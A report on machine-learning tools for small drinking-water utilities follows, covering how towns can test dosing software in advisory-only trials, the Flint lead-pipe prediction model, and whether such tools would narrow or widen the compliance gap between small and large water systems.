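Every state has a programme to build the capacity of its water systems, partly because a state without one would lose 20 percent of its annual federal grant for water loans, as Humphreys explains. State engineers know a plant's violations and its source water, so they could say which conditions a trial should include. But the federal requirements for these programmes do not mention testing software, and a town may hesitate to let its regulator watch a tool fail.

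Circuit riders are easier to invite. In May 2026 the US Department of Agriculture gave the National Rural Water Association a new five-year contract to provide them in all 50 states and Puerto Rico (USDA, 2026). The announcement mentions compliance, treatment and loan applications, but not AI. EPA also pays for the association's experts through a newer programme, RealWaterTA. According to Pagosa Daily Post's *EPA ‘Back-to-Basics’ Blueprint Could Help Rural Drinking Water Systems* (2026), the advice is free to communities, but they have to find money for any repairs elsewhere. This help can stop at short notice. Water Finance & Management reported that the association once expected a "stop work order" for its water circuit riders because funding had run short.

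Cybersecurity offers a precedent for adding specialists. USDA and the association placed cybersecurity circuit riders in Oregon and Vermont for a one-year study, and planned some security training for the ordinary riders in every state. Two or three AI specialists could support the existing riders in the same way, but Congress would have to pay for them. In 2026 AWWA was still urging Congress to pass a bill that would expand the cybersecurity program. In testimony to a House subcommittee in May, Tisdale (2026) recommended that Congress fund EPA to develop AI tools for small utilities, but those tools would need checking too.

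Some rural associations have commercial ties to companies whose tools they might have to judge. Alliance of Indiana Rural Water's *Lead Copper Resources LCRR* offers members "preferred pricing" from its partner 120Water, which sells compliance software and sampling kits. The Rural Water Association of Utah's *Associate Member Benefits* promises suppliers access to hundreds of utilities and notes that supporting members often speak at its training sessions. These ties don't show that an association has given biased advice, and a discount can be useful. But a town should ask whether its adviser's employer takes money from the vendor. If it does, a circuit rider from another state's association would be a better choice.

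Universities have much of the expertise needed to check vendors' tools. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, for example, built a model with the city's water utility, PWSA, to estimate which properties have lead pipes. But RLCore and Fontus Blue both came out of universities, so a professor may know a tool well because they helped to found the company that sells it. University courses can also have instructors with ties to vendors, as in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Water and Wastewater Sector*, where one instructor works for the engineering firm Jacobs and helped to develop its treatment optimisation software.

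Jacobs also runs treatment plants under contract. *Using AI at Treatment Facilities to Save Time and Money*, from the Kentucky-Tennessee Water Professionals Conference, describes how the firm has introduced its own tools for chemical dosing, aeration and maintenance at such plants. Jacobs staff have therefore seen these tools work and fail, which few academics have. Before hiring any consultant, a town should get a written statement that the firm neither sells a competing product nor earns a commission on the one being checked.

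A neighbouring utility that already owns the tool and draws from the same river may be the most useful source, because it can show the town its own records. Utilities have begun sharing their experience. At a Massachusetts Water Works Association class in November 2025, local utilities demonstrated how they use AI (announced in the association's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The town should ask its neighbour about the worst week with the tool, since a manager who chose it may prefer to talk about the best.

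Partnerships range from buying chemicals together to having one utility manage another. The most extensive form is a full merger, which federal law encourages. Humphreys notes that if a state approves a merger plan, regulators suspend enforcement for two years on the violations the plan covers. Private companies also promote takeovers. For example, Water Online's *Trust In Water Highlights Ways Private, Regulated Water Providers Are Partnering* presents successful cases from three states. A merger may give a town engineers who can judge software, but it ends local control and takes far more work than checking one tool.

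### A trial in the background

The safest way to test a dosing tool is to let it make recommendations that nobody follows. A small utility could run the trial like this:

1. The town, the vendor and a helper agree in writing on what to measure and what counts as a pass.
2. The tool receives live readings but has no connection to the pumps.
3. The operator chooses each dose before seeing the tool's recommendation.
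4. A log records the readings, the tool's version, its recommended dose, the operator's dose and the laboratory results.
5. The trial lasts at least a season and continues until it has covered an agreed number of difficult days, such as storms or a spring thaw.
6. After each update, the vendor runs the new version on the logged readings and the helper applies the same pass mark.

The laboratory results show only the effect of the operator's dose, because the tool's dose was never added to the water. For chlorine, simple arithmetic gives an approximate result for the tool's dose. If the operator dosed 2.0 milligrams per litre and 0.8 remained at the plant outlet, the tool's recommendation of 1.5 would have left about 0.3. Coagulant requires a jar test, with the operator's dose in one jar and the tool's in another. The helper should measure how much chlorine the water in each jar uses up as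 well as how clear it is, because the first agent at Drayton Valley produced clear water without any coagulant.

At a river plant, the pass mark might be that the tool's jar does at least as well as the operator's on eight of ten difficult days. A tool that does at least as well on only half of such days would pass about one trial in 18, while one that does so on nine days in ten would pass 93 percent of the time. If the vendor could choose among five unrelated measures after the trial, the weaker tool would pass on at least one of them about a quarter of the time, which is why the measure and the pass mark should be fixed beforehand. The helper could also add a rule that the tool fails if even one recommendation would leave the water with too little chlorine.

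A trial in calm conditions proves little because almost any tool can pass it, including one that repeats yesterday's dose. The table shows how high a tool's true failure rate on difficult days could still be, with 95 percent confidence, after a trial with no failures.

| Difficult days in the trial | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

A free 60-day trial in a dry summer belongs in the first row. The other rows are optimistic because they treat each day as a separate test, and three days of one storm give the helper less evidence than three separate storms. A plant with clean wells has fewer difficult days, but its trial should still include a hot spell, a burst main and a switch between wells.

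The town can add difficult days to the trial by giving the vendor readings from old storms and comparing the tool's doses with the jar tests from those days. This works only if the vendor did not train the model on the same storms. The helper should also withhold data from some of the trial's difficult days until an update is ready, because the vendor may otherwise train the new version on them. Carollo Engineers' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) for Potable Reuse* reports that models did very well in a similar blind test, predicting the monthly trend in pressure across a plant's membranes, though a slow monthly trend is probably easier to predict than a river in a storm.

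A background trial cannot test the connection to the equipment. At Drayton Valley, the software sent its commands to the wrong setpoint, a fault that would not appear in a log of recommendations. A tool that passes the trial should therefore run in advisory mode first, then in closed-loop mode only within tight PLC limits and with an operator present.

The helper might need two days to set up the log and one to analyse it. At an assumed $1,500 a day, the work would cost $4,500, which is more than seven years of the chlorine savings estimated for the imagined town of 1,500 people. Ten towns considering the same tool could share the cost of designing the test, though each would need its own log because its water is different.

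### How outsiders judged a model in Flint

Flint, Michigan, has almost 56,000 parcels of land, so its water utility is not small. But people with no knowledge of machine learning could follow how well the city's search for lead pipes was going, because each dig showed whether a pipe was lead.

In 2014 Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead from the pipes between the mains and the houses got into the drinking water. The city had to find those pipes before it could replace them. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) reports that 165 of the first 171 digs in the autumn of 2016 revealed lead in the city's part of the pipe. City records had suggested lead at only 40 percent of those homes. The researchers fitted a model to property data, water tests, the faulty records and the results of digs, and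 updated it as crews worked.

In 2017, crews using the model dug at 8,833 homes and replaced hazardous pipes at 6,228 of them, about 70 percent, according to BlueConduit's *MLive*, a summary of a local news report. The city then gave the engineering firm AECOM a $5 million contract to speed up the work, and AECOM set the model aside. By mid-December 2018, crews had explored 10,531 properties and found lead pipes at 1,567, or 15 percent, according to figures from The Atlantic quoted in WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning*. Water Online (2019) also covered the results.

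Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, confirmed the fall from the city's own excavation records. The share was 15 percent for the year and below 20 percent in every month. They also calculated the cost. Flint paid contractors $5,000 to replace a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace, so if a share *r* of digs succeed,

cost per pipe replaced = 5,000 + 3,000 × (1/*r* − 1)

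That gives about $6,300 at 70 percent and $22,000 at 15 percent. At those prices, the 8,964 unsuccessful digs in 2018 would have cost almost $27 million.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued over Flint's water, and a settlement in March 2019 required the city to return to the model. The share of successful digs rose again to about 70 percent. This recovery is good evidence for the model, since the rate probably would not have recovered if it had fallen in 2018 only because crews had already removed most of the lead.

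The 2018 records also served as an unplanned test, because the researchers had made their predictions before the year began and someone else decided where to dig. The totals below come from multiplying the number of digs in each voting precinct by the rates that Webb and colleagues published.

| Voting precincts | Digs in 2018 | Hazardous pipes predicted | Hazardous pipes found |
|---|---|---|---|
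| Five with the most digs | 1,565 | About 302 | About 133 |
| Five with the highest predicted share | 74 | About 63 | About 73 |

The model ranked the precincts correctly, though it overestimated the hazard where lead was scarce and underestimated it where lead was common. The ranking was enough to choose where to dig, but a council that budgeted from the model's percentages would have got the wrong total.

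The researchers had a stake in this result. The University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out* reports that members of the Flint team formed BlueConduit in 2019 to sell such predictions. BlueConduit gives the success rate for 2016 and 2017 as about 80 percent, higher than the 70 percent reported for 2017 alone. But the lawsuit had made the excavation records public, so anyone who doubted the researchers could count the digs themselves. A small utility could get the same protection by publishing the log of its background trial.

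This simple measure leaves out benefits such as the reassurance a family gets when a dig finds copper. WaterWorld reports that residents objected when crews replaced their neighbours' pipes but not theirs, and that project managers could not just tell them to trust the model. Tests of tap water would have been a worse measure of the model, because they depend on much more than where crews dig. The State of Michigan (2026) notes that Flint's water had met the federal action level for lead since July 2016, before most of the digging. The state announced in August 2026 that the pipe replacement was complete.

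Buyers should also check how a vendor defines its success rate. Webb and colleagues used "hit rate" to mean the share of digs that found a hazardous pipe, but Wastewater Digest's *Machine Learning Can Identify Harmful Lead Service Lines & Keep Cities Healthier* defines it as the share of correct predictions. By the second definition, a model that called every pipe safe would score well wherever lead is rare.

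Neither figure shows how many lead pipes the model has missed. To estimate that, a utility has to inspect a random sample of the pipes the model classifies as safe. If 60 such inspections found no lead, lead pipes would probably make up less than 5 percent of that group. At Flint's price of $3,000 a dig, the sample would cost $180,000, so a small town would need a cheaper inspection method.

Regulators have begun to require similar checks. Michigan told every water supply to submit a full inventory of its service lines by 2025 and to replace all the lead ones by 2040, according to *Machine Learning for Lead Line Replacement*. EPA's October 2024 lead rule requires utilities to inspect a random sample of the pipes they have listed as non-lead on weaker evidence, which would include a model's prediction. Inspectors have to see each pipe at two or more points, which often requires digging.

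### Guides and buying advice

The guide written most directly for small systems is Pham's overview, which the Environmental Finance Center Network (EFCN) published in January 2026. Pham advises them to start with a small pilot, such as leak detection, invest in sensors and data storage, train staff with help from universities or assistance providers, compare costs with benefits, choose tools that can explain their output, and look for outside funding. Leak detection is a sensible start because its errors do not affect treatment. But Pham does not say how long a pilot should last or what result should end it. Readers should also check the references, because the one for the first claim about EPA is a list of past webinars, and a tag in the link shows that the link came from ChatGPT.

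Carollo Engineers (2026) and three partners released a much fuller guide in July, the free *AI & Machine Learning Guidebook for Potable Reuse*. It covers pilot testing, cybersecurity and long-term maintenance, and recommends introducing a tool in phases. Potable reuse means turning wastewater into drinking water, which takes more treatment steps and sensors than most small plants have. A related project, NAWI's *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Process Control for Potable Reuse with Reverse Osmosis* (2022), includes large Californian utilities such as Orange County Water District. Carollo considers many of the guide's principles relevant to ordinary plants too. The federal government paid for the research and an independent panel advised on the guide, but Carollo sells machine-learning services and its partner Yokogawa makes control systems. A circuit rider could use the guidance on pilot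 testing and skip most of the rest.

Two Water Research Foundation projects also dealt with advanced plants. *Integration of High-Frequency Performance Data for Microbial and Chemical Compound Control* describes a system at a demonstration plant that gave operators earlier warning before forced shutdowns and sorted failures into faulty monitoring, faulty treatment and real changes in the water. A helper could label each large disagreement in a background trial the same way, so that the town learns whether to clean a probe, repair a pump or doubt the model. The second project applied machine learning to live wastewater data and produced a step-by-step monitoring framework. It found a need for sturdier sensors and better ways to tell sensor errors from real events (Water Research Foundation), which a small plant would also need.

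Money to buy or test such tools has been harder to find than advice. In 2021 Congress authorised $10 million a year for new drinking water technology at systems serving up to 100,000 people, but by late 2022 it had provided none of it, according to Humphreys.

In Water Online's *We Bought The AI Tool Too Early*, a utility manager concludes that the right data infrastructure has to come first. Before a town talks to any vendor, its operator could spend a year recording each day's dose, turbidity, temperature and chlorine level in a spreadsheet, along with every jar test and sensor repair. The record would help a new operator even if the town never bought a tool. If a vendor did call, the town could send the records from half of the difficult days with its questions about AI features and security, and keep the other half to test the tool.

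## Do these tools narrow or widen the compliance gap between small and large utilities?

Machine-learning tools could narrow or widen the gap, depending on who adopts them and what causes each utility's violations. Small community systems violate health standards more often than large ones, but many of their violations come from contaminated wells or neglected repairs, which better chlorine dosing would not fix. Large utilities will probably gain more from dosing tools at first, while small ones could gain more from help with sampling and reports, though much of that help needs no machine learning.

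Neither the published analyses of violations nor the trials in small plants measured a tool's effect on violations at utilities of different sizes. Arguments that the tools narrow or widen the compliance gap therefore rest on what causes the violations and on which utilities can afford and use the tools.

### How large the gap is

In the 2021 fiscal year, about 6.5 percent of community systems serving 10,000 people or fewer had a health-based violation, compared with about 4 percent of larger ones. EPA put the smaller systems' rate at 1.7 times that of the larger ones (the percentages here are rounded). For other violations, mostly failures to take samples, report results or notify customers, their rate was 1.3 times as high. These other violations affected 31 percent of all community systems, compared with 6 percent for health-based violations.

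The ratio of 1.7 probably understates the disadvantage of being small. Most small systems use wells, and systems that use only groundwater had a health-based violation rate of 5.4 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for those using rivers and lakes. In an EPA statistical model that accounted for water source and ownership, systems serving 500 people or fewer had about 2.8 times the odds of a health-based violation that systems serving 10,001 to 100,000 had. At rates this low, a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of percentages.

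"Small" also covers very different systems. Among systems with the same water source and type of owner, those serving 3,301 to 10,000 people had 43 percent lower odds of a health-based violation than those serving 500 or fewer. But size is a poor predictor of violations in any particular town, because size, source and ownership together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in the model. About 84 percent of community systems went five years without a health-based violation.

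The compliance gap can reverse when it is measured by people served instead of by number of systems, because one violation in a city can affect more people than a hundred in villages. EPA found health-based violations at 7.0 percent of rural systems and 4.5 percent of urban ones, but those systems served 5.1 percent of the rural population and 8.2 percent of the urban population.

### Why other analyses disagree

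Small water systems, those serving 3,300 people or fewer, were about as likely as larger ones to be an EPA enforcement priority in 2023. A system becomes a priority when its unresolved violations, scored by seriousness and duration, reach 11 points. EPA's *Providing Safe Drinking Water in America* reports that 93 percent of the priority systems that year were small, a widely quoted figure that makes the compliance gap look enormous. But about 93 percent of all public systems are that small, according to counts for early 2020 in *Trends in microbiological drinking water quality violations across the United States* (Michielssen, Vedrin and Guikema, 2020).

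Two analyses from the University of North Carolina also make the pattern less clear. The UNC Environmental Finance Center examined violations in the 2014 fiscal year, and Irvin, who worked at the same centre, examined violations from July 2015 to June 2016. The table compares their results with the others.

| Analysis | Systems counted | Result by size |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, fiscal 2021 | Community, split at 10,000 people | Small ones 1.7 times as likely to have a health-based violation |
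| EPA, 2023 | All public, split at 3,300 | Small ones were 93% of enforcement priorities, about their share of all systems |
| UNC Environmental Finance Center, fiscal 2014 | All public | No significant difference in health-based violations; fewer monitoring, reporting and notification violations only above 100,000 people |
| Irvin, 2015–16 | Community | 26.3% of those serving under 500 had some violation, against 16.9% above 100,000 |
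| Irvin, 2015–16 | All public | The smallest class was the least likely to have a violation |

Irvin's two rows use the same year and database, so the difference comes from which systems he counted. About two-thirds of public systems are not community systems, and nearly all of those are tiny. Many have simple equipment and fewer standards to meet, so they bring down the average for the smallest class. The figures for community systems are more relevant to a town deciding whether to buy a dosing tool.

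The rules also changed in April 2016. Before then, a system that took fewer than 40 samples a month committed a health-based violation if one of them contained coliforms, a group of mostly harmless bacteria that can signal contamination. These violations were very common and occurred at similar rates across most system sizes. In the 2013 fiscal year, 3 to 4 percent of systems in every size class up to 100,000 people had one. In the UNC centre's analysis of 2014, they could easily have hidden a gap between small and large systems in other health-based violations.

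Under the revised rule, a positive coliform sample leads to an assessment of the system. The utility has a health-based violation if it fails to complete the assessment or correct the problems found, or if the water exceeds the limit for *E. coli*, a bacterium that indicates faecal contamination. Michielssen and colleagues found that systems serving 500 people or fewer accounted for 83 percent of health-based coliform violations in 2015 and 93 percent in 2017. These systems made up 81 percent of all systems in both years, so their violation rate per system rose from about 1.15 times that of larger systems to about three times.

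*E. coli* violations barely changed, from 525 to 511, and the total number of coliform violations fell sharply, so the water had not become three times worse. A plausible explanation for the increase is that larger utilities have staff to complete the assessments, though the study did not identify the cause. Part of the increase also came from seasonal systems, such as campgrounds, that skipped a new start-up procedure. A change in what regulators count can therefore cause a steep rise in a ratio.

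The compliance gap also depends on the kind of violation. *Small towns, big challenges* (2019), a study of one state, found that very small community systems had significantly more monitoring and reporting violations than large ones, while medium-sized systems had significantly more breaches of contaminant limits. In Irvin's national data, 81 percent of violations at small community systems were not health-based, compared with 68 percent at large ones.

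These analyses point to a moderate gap in health-based violations between small and large community systems in recent years. The gap's true size is uncertain because of the missed samples. A utility that does not test its water cannot find a contaminant above the limit, so poor monitoring can make a small system's health record look better than it is.

### Which violations a tool could prevent

| Cause | Sign of its scale | What a tool could do | What the utility would still need |
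|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sample or late report | 31% of community systems had a violation that was not health-based | Remind the operator and fill in forms | Someone to take the sample |
| Poor dosing or stale water | Rules on disinfectants and their by-products: 28% of health-based violations | Recommend a dose or predict by-products | Laboratory tests and control over the treatment |
| Contaminant in the source | Rules on chemicals and radioactive substances: 19% | Help run treatment equipment once it exists | The equipment, a cleaner well or a connection to another system |
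| Defect left unrepaired | Groundwater rule: 23% | Help decide what to repair first | The repair |
| Lack of money | Not a violation in itself, but can lead to any of the others | Save a little on chemicals | Higher rates, a grant or a merger |

It is hard to tell how much software could reduce violations for missed samples, because the records do not show how many are really late paperwork. For most rules, the federal database gives failures to sample and failures to report the same code, but the revised coliform rule has separate codes. EPA studied systems that served fewer than 1,000 people and had persistent violations. The 1,547 systems with violations that were not health-based had 5,530 coliform rule violations for not sampling and 532 for not reporting. A language model that drafted every report perfectly would have addressed at most 9 percent of these coliform rule violations, unless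 it also got the operator to take the sample.

These systems were unusually bad, and a typical late report may have a simpler cause. Even so, a calendar that sends reminders might prevent as many missed samples as a machine-learning tool. It could also greatly reduce the number of recorded violations, because regulators record a separate one for each chemical the utility failed to test for. If a rule covers 20 chemicals, one forgotten sampling round can result in 20 violations.

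Machine-learning tools have the most to offer where dosing is poor. Trihalomethanes and other chlorine by-products keep forming while water sits in pipes and tanks. An operator can often reduce them by removing more organic matter before adding chlorine, or by changing the chlorine dose. EPA judged that operational changes could resolve many by-product violations. Among 334 systems with persistent health-based violations, the barrier officials most often reported alongside by-product violations was an inability to solve treatment problems.

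But a dosing tool could not prevent all of these violations. More than half of the community systems that broke the newer by-product rule bought at least some of their water already treated. EPA found a violation rate of 4.9 percent among systems that buy water and 1.4 percent among the rest. A town that buys treated water has little control over how much organic matter or chlorine it contains on arrival. The town could flush its pipes or keep less water in its tank, but the supplier has to make the main correction at its plant.

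A tool that cuts chlorine to reduce by-products could also leave too little to control microbes. Conversely, Scanlon, Fakhreddine and colleagues warn in *Drivers of Spatiotemporal Variability in Drinking Water Quality in the United States* that more disinfection can reduce coliform violations but increase by-product violations. The tool's goal would have to include the limits for both microbes and by-products.

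Scanlon and colleagues used a machine-learning model to find which features of a county and its water systems best predicted each type of violation. For disinfection by-products, the strongest predictor was whether the water came from the surface, and system size was also a leading predictor. For arsenic, the main predictors were rainfall, drought and how quickly groundwater is replenished. The model had only county-level locations, and its predictors are not proven causes. Still, it makes sense that system size was not a main predictor for arsenic, because arsenic enters many wells from the surrounding rock, whatever the operator does.

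Removing arsenic usually requires construction. Hillview Water Company in Oakhurst, California, supplied water that exceeded the limits for uranium and arsenic for years, and its president said the problem took 24 years to solve completely. The project took 12 years, cost $19 million, and included new wells, an arsenic removal plant and a separate uranium removal system. A model could not have replaced this equipment, though it could have helped the company run it afterwards, much as the California team used models to help run its desalination units.

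Contaminants like these were especially common at the 334 persistent violators, where arsenic, nitrate, radioactive substances and other inorganic chemicals accounted for 58 percent of health-based violations and by-products for 32 percent. A dosing tool may therefore help least at the systems with the longest records of unsafe water.

Fixing groundwater violations also tends to require physical work. In 2019, regulators cited 83 percent of the systems that broke the health-based part of the groundwater rule for failing to correct a serious defect found during an inspection. The defects most often concerned the water source. An operator with a badly sealed well already knows about the problem from the inspector's written findings, but may lack the time, money or board approval to fix it.

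Poor finances are more clearly linked to missed samples than to unsafe water. The UNC Environmental Finance Center matched the finances of 1,190 small systems in Alabama, Arizona, Georgia and North Carolina with their violations. Systems whose revenue did not cover operating costs and depreciation were 67 percent more likely to have a monitoring or reporting violation, but not significantly more likely to have a health-based one. The centre could not tell whether the shortfalls or the violations came first. A utility short of money may have nobody to take samples, or weak management may cause both problems.

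### Why the gap might narrow

Small utilities have more violations to prevent and less in-house expertise. In a 2024 briefing, EPA attributed many of their compliance problems to weak technical, managerial or financial capacity. A tool's advice could be entirely new to a town with one part-time operator, while a city may already employ an engineer who understands by-products and knows some of it. Decision Blue combines software with human coaching, which gives the town access to expertise it could not hire full-time.

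Tools that help with reporting could quickly reduce the number of systems on the violators' list. Irvin found that most systems with any violation in 2015–16 had only one, usually not a health-based one. Preventing a town's only missed sample would take it off the list, while a system with ten violations would stay on after avoiding one. The pilot in Victoria, Virginia, that turns handwritten logs into spreadsheets is meant to help with this kind of work, but its developers have not published results on violations.

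Early warning of a falling chlorine level at midnight is more useful at an unattended plant than at one with a night shift. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that "smart" water technology could provide real-time data and improve monitoring, but they mention it only in passing and did not test it. An ordinary low-chlorine alarm would also catch many of these drops in chlorine without a fitted model.

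The compliance figures might miss some of the benefit. EPA counted a system as in violation if it had an unresolved violation on any day in the previous four quarters. If early warning shortened a violation from eleven months to one, customers would be much safer, but EPA would still count the system as in violation. In the 2021 data, 30 percent of systems with health-based violations had gone more than a year without resolving them.

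A small system could also benefit from a tool it doesn't own. If it buys treated water from a utility that uses software to remove more organic matter, the level of disinfection by-products should fall in its own pipes too. One purchase by a large supplier could then prevent violations in several small towns. This is one of the stronger arguments that tools could narrow the gap, because the towns would not need sensors, training data or spare time.

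### Why the gap might widen

The first obstacle is price. A hypothetical subscription of $6,000 a year would cost $10 per household in a town with 600 homes and 30 cents in a city with 20,000. In the four states the UNC centre studied, 47 percent of small systems did not take in enough revenue to cover their running costs and depreciation. The utilities that miss the most samples are therefore often the least able to pay for help.

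The small utilities that buy tools may also be better run and better funded than those that don't. Suppose a tenth of small utilities adopt a tool, but they account for only a twentieth of the group's violations. Even if the tool prevents the same share of violations at every utility, it will prevent half as many as the adoption rate suggests. A vendor might then cite its customers' excellent compliance record, even though most of them had that record before they bought the tool.

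Large utilities already have more of the equipment and staff that the tools need, while Pham reports that many small ones lack sensors or SCADA. A town could spend its budget on a new turbidity meter and have nothing left for the software.

Small systems also produce fewer measurements to fit and check a model. EPA estimates that community systems take from about 50 to more than 1,000 compliance samples a year, depending on their size and water source. Continuous sensors can supply millions of readings, but they cannot replace laboratory tests for most contaminants.

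Very small community systems test for by-products less often than large ones do, so errors also last longer. If a tool raised the chlorine dose and by-products with it, a large utility might detect the increase at its next test, while a small one might not test for months. The error could therefore do more harm in the small town, even though it would be less likely to appear in the town's record.

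A small utility may struggle to make the vendor correct such an error. A city that pays $500,000 a year can demand an engineer, a change to the model or a discount, while a town that pays $6,000 may have to wait in a support queue. The vendor also has more reason to design the tool for the city's plant.

Dosing tools seem more likely to widen the gap than narrow it in the next few years. The obstacles to adoption already exist, while the benefits to small utilities depend on vendors making a cheap tool that works with few sensors. Tools that help with reporting could narrow the gap, because they are cheaper and small utilities need them more. Their value will depend on whether operators use the time saved to take the samples they now miss.

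### An illustrative model of the ratio

Simple arithmetic shows how much adoption could matter. Suppose that 30 percent of health-based violations are preventable by a tool and that the tool stops half of those. A group's violations then fall by 15 percent if every utility in it adopts the tool, and by proportionally less if only some do. The new ratio of small to large utilities' violation rates is

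new ratio = 1.7 × (1 − 0.15 × *s*) / (1 − 0.15 × *l*)

where *s* and *l* are the shares of small and large utilities that adopt. If 60 percent of large utilities and 10 percent of small ones adopt, the ratio is 1.7 × 0.985 / 0.91, or about 1.84. The table starts from 40 violators per 1,000 large systems and 68 per 1,000 small ones.

| Adoption | Large violators per 1,000 | Small violators per 1,000 | Ratio | Difference |
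|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 68.0 | 1.70 | 28.0 |
| 60% of large, 10% of small | 36.4 | 67.0 | 1.84 | 30.6 |
| 10% of large, 60% of small | 39.4 | 61.9 | 1.57 | 22.5 |
| 60% of both | 36.4 | 61.9 | 1.70 | 25.5 |
| No large, all small | 40.0 | 57.8 | 1.45 | 17.8 |

In the second row, both groups improve, but the gap widens because large utilities improve faster. With equal adoption, the difference between the groups shrinks but the ratio stays the same, so a vendor could describe the result as progress while a critic could say there was none.

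Most of the gap remains even in the last row. If no large utility used a tool, the tool would have to prevent 41 percent of violations across all small utilities to make the two rates equal, but only 30 percent are preventable in the model.

The 30 percent figure for preventable violations is an assumption. It is close to the share of health-based violations that fall under the by-product rules, but a town that buys treated water could not prevent many of those, and a tool might prevent some violations of other rules. The preventable share may also differ by utility size. By-product violations are more common among systems that use surface water, as most large ones do, while contaminated sources and uncorrected defects are more common among groundwater systems. If half of large utilities' violations were preventable but only a fifth of small utilities' were, 60 percent adoption in both groups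 would raise the ratio to 1.88.

The model also leaves out any violations the tool might cause. Suppose that among small adopters it prevents 15 percent of violations, but unnoticed errors add 20 percent. With 60 percent of small utilities and 10 percent of large ones adopting, small violators would rise to 70 per 1,000 and the ratio to 1.78. In this case, the wider gap would mean worse water in small towns. But the ratio was even higher in the second row, where both groups improved, so a regulator has to look at the two rates separately.

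Adoption mainly by large utilities would widen the gap, but it may help more people. About 2,880 small and 180 large community systems had health-based violations in the 2021 data. If 60 percent of large utilities and 10 percent of small ones adopted the tool, about 17 fewer large systems and 43 fewer small ones would be in violation. If each system served the average number of people for its group, nearly a million people would benefit, more than 90 percent of them customers of large utilities. If the adoption rates were reversed, about 260 fewer small systems and three fewer large ones would be in violation, but only about 530,000 people would benefit. On these estimates, a state would protect more people by subsidising tools for its cities first, but it would have to start with small towns to narrow the gap.
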